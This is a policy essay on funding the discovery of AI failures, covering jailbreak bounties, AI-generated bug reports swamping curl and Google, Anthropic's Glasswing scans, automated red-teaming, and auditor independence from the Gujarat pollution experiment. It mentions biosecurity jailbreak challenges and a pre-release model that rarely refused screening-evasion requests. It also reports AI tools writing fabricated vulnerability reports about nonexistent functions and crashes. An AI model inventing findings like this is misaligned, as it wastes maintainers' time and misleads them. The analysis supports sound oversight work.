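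For medicines, such a standard could be fairly simple. The developer might pay for any answer that recommends a dangerous dose in at least five of 100 attempts, provided two independent pharmacists agree that the dose could put a patient in hospital. It could count all errors fixed by the same repair as one discovery, and pay extra for showing which other drugs and languages they affect. This would work for the warfarin error because dangerous doses are already a known category, but it would not help with a kind of harm that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

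### What a $25,000 challenge can reveal

OpenAI's biology bounties avoid most of these problems by defining success in advance. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to whoever first found one jailbreak prompt that got the model to answer ten set questions about biological and chemical safety, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts.

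The rules make a claim easy to check but limit what OpenAI can learn from it. The 2025 challenge covered one model. The next, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered one model only in the desktop version of its coding tool, Codex. It had five questions. A jailbreak that works on four of them may be just as useful to someone who needs only those four answers, but OpenAI could choose to give it a smaller award or nothing.

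Paying only the first winner also discourages people from trying. If 50 equally good researchers entered and there were a 50% chance that one of them succeeded, each could expect only $250 from the main prize. After somebody wins, the others have little financial reason to look for a second jailbreak, even though attackers need only one that still works.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the challenge into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It did not mention in its announcement whether anyone had won before. The higher reward might mean that the safeguards had become harder to beat, that too few good researchers had applied, or that OpenAI valued the discovery more. An unclaimed prize is encouraging if 100 experts have spent months on the problem, but it means little if five people tried for an afternoon.

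Participants can't say which it was. The 2025 terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement, and accepted applicants still have to sign one. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but researchers also need OpenAI's permission to describe how the test worked or to warn another developer whose model may have the same weakness.

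A recent evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much more an outsider can learn with better access and permission to publish. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, began testing the model three weeks before its release and received versions with different safeguards turned off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One early version, tested without its separate filters, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

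The versions with all their safeguards had refused those requests throughout. A bounty hunter using the finished product would therefore have seen nothing wrong and earned nothing, even though one layer of protection was missing underneath. SecureBio published its findings two weeks after the release without including instructions for misusing the model. OpenAI could similarly publish how many people took part in its bounties, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded, while keeping the prompts secret.

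## Who pays for checking reports when AI does the searching?

Bounties work best when searching for flaws takes a lot of work and checking a report takes little. For software flaws, AI tools have reversed this. Someone with a good model can produce a detailed report in minutes, but the recipient still has to work out whether it is true, how much it matters and how to fix the flaw.

Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each accepted flaw, and an AI tool writes reports that are right 3% of the time. If each report costs $1 of computing, the sender spends $1 for an expected reward of $30 and has a strong incentive to send hundreds. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report, the company spends $100 per report on checking.

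### The hours behind each real finding

Suppose the company receives 1,000 reports and spends an hour checking each. If 15% are valid, it spends 6.7 hours of checking per valid report. If only 3% are valid, that rises to 33 hours.

Extra false reports increase the time it takes to confirm each real flaw. If true reports increase at the same rate, that time stays the same, but the total work still grows. For example, if the company receives 5,000 reports and 15% are valid, each real flaw still takes 6.7 hours to confirm. But the checking now takes 5,000 hours, and there are 750 flaws to repair instead of 150. At five hours per repair, that adds another 3,750 hours.

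### What happened to curl

The software project curl has had both problems. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, writes in *The pressure* that the free data-transfer program has perhaps thirty billion installations. Curl's bug bounty opened in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the rewards, but curl's own team checked the reports.

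In earlier years, more than 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) classed about a fifth of that year's reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a model. Some described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. According to CoClaw's summary of the post, each report typically occupied three or four members of the security team for 30 minutes to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 working hours per report, or 30 to 240 hours per real vulnerability if 5% of reports are valid.

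Stenberg tried milder remedies before curl ended its bounty in January 2026. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough.

AI tools alone do not explain the surge in reports. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable open-source programmes, such as those of Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspects that paying for reports was a large part of the explanation, but those programmes also paid for them.

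Reports fell after the bounty closed and then came back in greater numbers, although curl still paid nothing. This time most were accurate. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to March 2026, and daily.dev's summary of it gives a valid share of 15% to 16%. Removing the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but AI models were also improving quickly, so it is hard to tell how much the closure helped.

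In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week, and 5% were valid, which meant one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By mid-2026 it was getting more than one report a day, and 15% were valid, which meant at least one real vulnerability a week. The rate of discovery had risen about tenfold without a bounty, but every vulnerability found in curl since October 2023 has been of low or medium severity.

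Better reports can also take longer to check. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that checking each one takes hours to days, and notes that people running the same tools send duplicates. The repair is usually quick. In an October issue of a weekly newsletter, Stenberg described several days with about ten new reports each.

That month, curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports, which make up over 90% of submissions, in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and write the warnings to users. This spreads the work, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before curl fixes it. That trade-off is reasonable for minor flaws but would be a bad one for a working jailbreak.

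### GitHub and Google restrict their bounties

GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, split its bug bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one in July 2026. It pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw in the invitation-only programme and $10,000 in the public one (GitHub, 2026). A researcher can qualify for the invitation-only programme with one critical finding, two of high severity, four of medium or seven of low. Newcomers to the public programme get up to four submissions to establish a record.

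Google went further and, on October 1, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Google has promised an update in early 2027. Meanwhile, it directs researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements instead of reports.

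Neither company published the number of reports or the share that were valid, so outsiders can't calculate how many hours each company spent checking reports for every valid one. Wang and colleagues found that even in 2023 and 2024, most reports to Google's bounty programs did not lead to a product bug, so the problem is partly old.

Google's complaint seems to conflict with Stenberg's view, in *ignore the slop*, that AI-written reports are now typically accurate. Some of the difference may come from what counts as a "valid" report. At curl in 2026, about 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, and another 43% described bugs with no security impact. A company that accepts only vulnerabilities would reject about 85% of such reports, even though more than half point to something worth fixing. People who want money also have more reason to send bad reports to Google than to curl.

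### Who bears the cost of each remedy?

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Effect on newcomers | Effect on unusual findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit, returned if the report is valid | Reporters | Deters people with little money | Deters anyone unsure of acceptance |
| Reputation threshold | Reporters without a record | Few chances to make mistakes | Little, once a reporter has a record |
| Invitation only | Researchers left out | Must prove themselves elsewhere first | Loses those that outsiders make |
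| Required proof | Reporters, in time and computing | Favours technical skill | Excludes harms that are hard to demonstrate |
| AI triage | The receiver | Treats everyone alike, if well designed | May reject what looks unfamiliar |

A small deposit can stop mass reporting. With a $1,000 reward and a 3% chance of success, a sender would lose money on average if they forfeited more than about $31 for each rejected report. A $31 deposit would hardly deter a pharmacist with a 40% chance of acceptance, since the expected reward is $400 and the expected loss is $19. But the nurse who reports the Swahili error without wanting a reward would have to risk $31 to help the developer. Stenberg has decided against charging for now, because international payments and refunds create work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

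Reputation thresholds are gentler, but four attempts may not be enough for a newcomer to submit a valid report. If each report has a 15% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of the four is valid is 48%.

A receiver who requires a working demonstration can run it to filter out invented crashes, but the demonstration doesn't establish that a bug is dangerous. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, November 2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in one email from a free Anthropic scanning service. They came with reproducers, which are files that trigger the fault. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it described.

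That last report also shows a risk of AI triage. A model can discard duplicates and run demonstrations cheaply, but deciding whether a bug matters requires knowing how people use the software. If the model rejects a true report, the mistake will go unnoticed unless somebody rechecks a sample of its rejections.

An AI developer could reasonably treat paid and unpaid reports differently. It could require proof from anyone claiming a large bounty but let the nurse send a screenshot through a short form for free. The developer earns money from the chatbot, so it has a much weaker case than a volunteer project for passing the cost of checking on to her.

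### When a developer searches other people's software

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's Mythos model to find flaws in widely used software. About 50 partner organisations search their own code. Anthropic searches open-source projects and pays six outside security firms to reproduce the findings, judge their severity and write the reports. The projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to fix the flaws.

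By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities found by Mythos and its other models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of them real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws, or 12%. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of those reports without the firms' check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The maintainers who received them had to triage the reports themselves as well as fix the flaws.

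The number of reported flaws without a known patch has grown from about 1,500 in May to 4,458. In May the same dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Since then, about 150 reports but only 23 patches have been added each week.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the 94.2% figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. At curl, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were real bugs, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard. The model also tends to overrate severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that outside reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, and confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

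The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it did not change the details. But they still can't assess most of the findings. The security company VulnCheck calculated five months into the project that Anthropic had withdrawn more findings (245) than maintainers had fixed (202).

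Anthropic has put much more into searching than into helping maintainers. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Credits can help maintainers draft patches, but they don't pay wages. In March, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had jointly given $12.5 million for open-source security, according to OpenSSF (2026), one of the two bodies managing the money. The Linux Foundation says maintainers lack the resources to handle the findings they receive from automated tools. $12.5 million divided among the 680 projects that have received Anthropic's reports would be about $18,000 each, enough for a few months of part-time help.

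Repairs go faster when organisations search their own code. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of Glasswing's findings by about the same date.

Finders can also do more of the repair work themselves. The security company Trail of Bits lists 466 accepted fixes for 2,036 potential bugs in its own AI-assisted project, or 23%. The projects differ, so this is only a rough comparison with Glasswing's 12%. Staff at another company, Aisle, have written dozens of changes to curl's code. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits them with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person, and praises the skilled people behind the tools.

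An AI developer with a large budget could therefore reasonably pay for checking its reports, a tested patch and some of the maintainer's time whenever it searches somebody else's software. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A slower pace would ease their workload, but it would not keep the flaws secret for long. Stenberg expects that if curl had not asked Anthropic for a scan, other people with similar tools would have found the same problems.

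### AI systems that test other AI systems

Developers also use AI to look for failures in AI models. In Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, one model plays the user in conversations with the model under test, and another grades the results. A person still has to choose what to look for and decide whether a flagged answer is really a failure.

Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's model runs 100,000 automated conversations about medicines, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. At the automated rate in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, the run costs about $157. If the grading model catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it produces 1,089 flags, of which 90 are correct. A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each flag needs 91 hours, which costs about $1,800 at $20 an hour. Checking the flags makes up 92% of the total cost.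 If the grading model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the safe answers, checking would cost about $320.

Agents cost much more to test, but automated review can still make very large searches possible. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins would have taken people decades, though the Claude model that reviewed them could have missed some break-ins.

A chatbot doesn't crash when it gives the wrong dose, so an automated search can find such errors only as reliably as its grader recognizes them. An outsider who finds a fault in a hosted model also can't send a patch for it, whereas Aisle's staff do send patches for curl.

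If the grader handles Swahili poorly, the ten dangerous answers it misses could all be in Swahili, and running more automated conversations would not reveal them. For each language, the developer could have pharmacists read 200 answers that the grader had passed as safe. At five minutes per answer, that would cost about $330 per language, twice as much as the whole automated run.

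## Who should pay the auditors?

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays, the auditor can lose a client by reporting bad news. For example, a developer that hires pharmacists to check its grading model also decides which languages they read and whether to hire them again next year. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from India, where factory auditors became far more truthful after researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. Those auditors were measuring known pollutants, however, so the same changes are less certain to help auditors find unknown failures in AI systems.

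### What a lenient auditor gains

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a subtler example, a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

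An auditor gains by softening a report if *qF* is greater than *bL*. Here *F* is the profit from the client's future business, *q* is the increase in the chance of keeping that business if the report is soft, *b* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is the auditor's loss if caught. Suppose future contracts would bring $1 million in profit and a soft report raises the chance of keeping them by 50 percentage points, for an expected gain of $500,000. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million to deter the auditor. If the client has no say in who audits it next, *q* is zero, and even a small penalty is enough unless the client offers a bribe.

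An AI auditor can also be lenient without writing anything false, for example by leaving Swahili out of the test plan. Anyone who reran its tests would get the same results, so *b* would be close to zero.

Auditors can lose access to models as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models. METR takes no payment from AI companies but still needs access to their models, so changing who pays would not remove all the pressure on auditors to stay on good terms with developers.

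### An experiment with 473 factories

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory originally hired and paid its own auditor. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the state could withdraw its certification for false reports. Yet factories could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

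Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid auditors from a central pool. The flat rate of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover the cost of the work and nearly twice the 24,000 that plants in the old system reported paying on average. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

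| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that repeat visits placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat visits found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the new system.

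Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The size is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly above the limit had less to fear from an honest audit.

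Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the people making the repeat visits began colluding with the auditors. Under both the old and new systems, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year.

### Which part of the package worked?

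The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat visits, because all 233 plants got all three at the same time. The accuracy bonuses started later, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, but there was no comparison group that year with the other three changes and without the bonuses.

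The inequality above suggests why each part might fail alone. Repeat visits raise *b*, but auditors known for leniency still win clients as long as plants choose their auditors. Random assignment lowers *q*, but a plant could still bribe an auditor whom nobody checks. Higher pay without checks would only increase auditors' profits.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the system allocates auditors at random, sets their fees in advance and has academic experts carry out rechecks. J-PAL adds that software makes the assignments, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence them, and that plants pay a fixed price. Polluters therefore still pay for their audits, but they no longer choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. AI regulators could copy this version without finding new funding.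 However, the experiment tested payment from a central pool, so it doesn't show how well the statewide version works.

### What would carry over to AI?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to take the same measurements. AI has far fewer auditors, and they have different specialities. A public body could choose auditors at random from those qualified in each subject, so that biological-risk specialists such as SecureBio wouldn't be in the same draw as a team of Swahili-speaking pharmacists. It could keep each pairing for several years, since an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in financial auditing for the same reason.

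A second team could do something close to the repeat visits by rerunning a random fifth of the auditor's tests, provided the developer preserved the exact version of the model. But this would expose only false results, and for AI the bigger problem is probably failures the auditor never looks for.

A theoretical proposal by Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues cite, could give the payer some measure of how well an auditor has searched. An inspector's employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a separate team could plant 20 known faults in a private copy of the model, including some bad medical advice in Swahili. An auditor who found 12 would have a detection rate of about 60%, though with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the auditor also found six real faults that were about as hard to spot as the planted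 ones, roughly four more would probably remain. The estimate would be rough because planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

### Four possible payers

| Payer | Who chooses the auditor | Reason to want a thorough audit | Reason to want a lenient one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Finds failures before customers or courts do | Bad findings cost sales and create evidence for lawsuits |
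| Pooled fund | The fund | Its reputation depends on good audits | Contributors may object or leave |
| Insurer | The insurer | It pays the claims | Strict audits may drive clients to rivals |
| State | A public agency | It answers to the public | Political pressure, or a wish to attract AI companies |

Brundage and colleagues considered these options, along with fees from large business customers, and endorsed none of them. They see a significant risk of rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work, so they recommended more research.

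Their caution is reasonable, though AVERI, the organisation Miles Brundage leads, has funders with a stake in the answer. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), they include the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI systems, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors. Brundage told Fortune that large businesses might also demand audits of the models they buy. A small pharmacy chain could not insist on an audit the way a bank probably could.

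### How large would a pooled fund be?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. In July 2025 they put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare these amounts with the average audit fees of large listed American companies. Because the fee is a percentage of spending, it would grow with the industry, and a company that spent $200 billion in a year would owe $100 million.

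Capital spending is an awkward base for the fee, however. It can include warehouses and offices, and it can leave out most of the costs of a developer that rents computers from a cloud company and records the rent as an operating expense. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, contains a more suitable definition. It counts spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not the company records it as capital.

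The bill's largest class of developers starts at $10 billion of such spending over three years. A company at that threshold would pay only about $1.7 million a year at a rate of 0.05%. The rate would have to be 0.3% to raise $10 million a year from that company.

If the fund raised $150 million a year and each specialist cost $500,000, including computing and overheads, it could employ 300 people. Since the field had only a few hundred full-time specialists in January 2026, the fund might run short of skilled people before money. It would then have to train new specialists or hire from other professions, such as pharmacy.

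Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. The fund would rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference. Rotation alone would probably do little, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit on auditors when 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. If the fund were voluntary, any company it assesses could also stop paying after a damaging report. A compulsory fee, as in extended producer responsibility, would prevent that.

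### Would insurers do better?

In August 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argued for compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to auditors whom developers select. An insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money, so it would have reason to want an accurate assessment. Another article from the institute notes that insurers also profit when risk falls after they sell a policy. So they have reason to monitor their clients and pay for safety research, as car insurers did with headlight design.

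But many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that by April, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. *The coverage gap* describes Verisk's standard wording for excluding generative AI. Most US commercial insurers use Verisk's policy language. Insurers are retreating partly because thousands of businesses rely on a few models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

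A few specialists sell insurance for AI. One of them, AIUC, puts AI systems through thousands of simulated attacks before insuring them, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Other insurers include AI cover in standard policies for technology companies with no AI-specific assessment, so insurers can evidently take on AI risk without looking for failures.

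The size of the policy also limits how much an insurer will spend looking for failures. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million, and reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover in total. An insurer with a $50 million limit would pay $1 million for an audit only if it expected the audit to cut the chance of a full payout by at least two percentage points. If the failure would cause $1 billion of harm, the audit would be worth $1 million to society if it cut the chance by just a tenth of a percentage point.

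Compulsory insurance with higher limits would narrow that gap, but only if insurers were willing to sell it. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for the largest losses. An article from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers probably can't model AI risks accurately or persuade clients to take meaningful precautions. When insurers tried to play a similar role in cybersecurity, they did little to reduce their clients' overall exposure.

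Even a careful insurer would have little reason to look for the warfarin error, because a patient who doesn't connect the bleeding to the chatbot won't make a claim.

### Auditors with a government licence

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a government-licensed private auditor. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the theory, calling it "regulatory markets". The government decides what results developers must achieve, and licensed organisations compete to oversee the developers and check those results. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed a similar system, which Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators do and can update their methods faster. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate entities. But the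 tester would still depend financially on the builder if the builder chose and paid it.

The main bills would have developers hire their own auditors. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, and it was still a proposal in August, according to Fortune (2026). Under the act, developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. Those that have spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their plans and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months.

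The conflict rules for the yearly audit forbid the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year. For IVOs, the bill leaves the details to regulations, which would have to cover conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and independence from the AI industry. The bill itself does not require random assignment, rotation or a central pool. If only five developers were large enough to need an IVO, one of them could easily be an IVO's only client.

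Several other provisions would make leniency riskier. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. Developers that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Officials could also, at their discretion, order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to the repeat visits in Gujarat, which were assigned at random.

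An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But disasters are rare, which weakens this threat. If an IVO overlooks a danger with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one.

Victims usually couldn't sue the IVO either, because the bill gives IVOs immunity over catastrophic harm from models they assess, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. That protection might lead more organisations to do the work, but it removes one reason to do it carefully. The developer gets no similar immunity. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan says the bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic AI risks, and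 names an Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

| Scheme | Who selects the auditor | Legal benefit for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer, which also pays | None | House bill, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | None; the IVO gets immunity | House bill, July 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, which also pays | Certification helps in court but is not a full shield | Law since spring 2026 |
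| California SB 813 | Typically the developer, which also pays | Shield against damages claims | Failed in 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developer must find evaluators | Presumption that it complies with the AI Act | Voluntary |

The Institute for Law & AI describes the state schemes. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs during a multi-year pilot. California's bill would have had the state attorney general accredit the private organisations that set the standards. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

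Brundage and colleagues report that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a company from the rule, so a fund that trained more evaluators would make the rule harder to avoid. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

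### Can a liability shield pay for itself?

Ball's proposal, as *Liability for misuse of models* describes it, would shield certified developers from liability for harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Fathom's approach is milder. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, courts would presume that a certified company had met a heightened standard of care, but a victim could try to prove otherwise.

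A liability shield could lead developers to search more where liability is weak. In the running example, a developer that expects only one in ten harms to lead to a successful claim searches 2.94 units, leaving a 5.3% chance of failure. If certification removed its liability completely, the developer would accept a standard requiring up to about 3.7 units. At that level, the chance of failure would fall to 2.5%.

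But the developer would prefer an easier standard. If it could choose an IVO that required only 2.5 units, the chance of failure would rise to 8%, which is higher than under weak liability. Under either standard, patients harmed by the remaining failures could no longer claim damages. A shield therefore makes it even more important that developers can't choose the most lenient auditor.

### Do audits discover new failures?

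The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would mainly confirm compliance. It responds to Ball's complaint in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that existing laws gave nobody a way to verify whether AI companies follow their own safety plans. Such an audit can still expose serious problems. An auditor who compared Anthropic's promised safeguards with the systems actually running might well have noticed that the filters on its contractor platforms were off, long before 11 months had passed. If a developer had promised to test medical advice in every language it supports, an auditor could find that it had skipped Swahili, but someone would still have to test the advice in Swahili to discover the warfarin error.

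Supporters of IVOs promise more. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article about an earlier version of the bill by an author from Fathom, describes verification as an "independent crash test" of AI products. A crash test can reveal a new fault, but only in a kind of accident that somebody has already thought of. The FRONTIER Act also limits an IVO's assessment to catastrophic risks. The harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bad advice that injured 1,000 warfarin patients one at a time would not qualify.

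Current outside assessments have a similarly narrow focus. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators with non-public access mostly test what models can do and how they tend to behave, mainly in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology, hacking and deception. These tests can find new failures there, but auditors rarely verify companies' safety claims, partly because the claims are too vague to check.

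An auditor's request for complete records can also lead a company to discover a failure itself, even if the auditor's own tests find nothing. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR.

Whoever pays could reserve part of each audit for open-ended searching. If an audit cost $1 million and the payer set aside 20%, the $200,000 would buy 10,000 hours of pharmacists' time at $20 an hour. If every 100 hours had a one-in-four chance of producing an accepted error, as in the bounty example, the pharmacists would make about 25 discoveries, or fewer if they found the same errors. The auditor would have to be free to choose which drugs and languages to test, because a developer that never thought of Swahili would be unlikely to ask for it to be tested.

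## What should governments pay for?

Governments should pay mainly for searches that no company would fund and for reporting systems open to all companies. Most public money for finding AI failures now goes to institutes that test the most advanced models for national security risks, often before release. Those tests may prevent disasters, but checking whether a model can help build a bioweapon is unlikely to reveal whether it gives bad advice in Swahili about a missed warfarin tablet.

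### Searches that nobody else will buy

Nobody can make money by discovering the warfarin error, and no patient has enough at stake to pay for a search. The same problem arises with popular open-weight models whose makers have gone out of business. A government can collect a little from everyone and pay the pharmacists.

Governments can waste money on tests that developers would have run anyway, so a public institute achieves more by testing what developers neglect, such as how systems perform in languages with few paying customers.

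Some searches for failures require classified information. For example, a developer can't easily check whether its model's advice on nuclear weapons is right, because the correct answers are classified. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar connections, since it lists a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ as its interim director.

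Other searches need legal force. For example, only the companies have the records that would show whether a chatbot makes people slightly less likely to see a doctor, and only a government can make them hand the records over.

### What the public institutes do

| Institute | Money | Power over developers | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | None of its own; it relies on agreements | Trend reports and research, for example on hacking and persuasion |
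| US centre, part of the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | None of its own; it relies on agreements | Had stopped publishing test reports by August 2026 |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | From the EU budget | Can demand documents and access to models, and impose fines | Mainly guidelines and a code of practice |

The UK institute has the strongest record. It had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025 and found every one vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it also found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release. Those fixes protected users, but the vulnerabilities never reached a deployed system. Without an exact number, nobody can calculate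 the cost per vulnerability.

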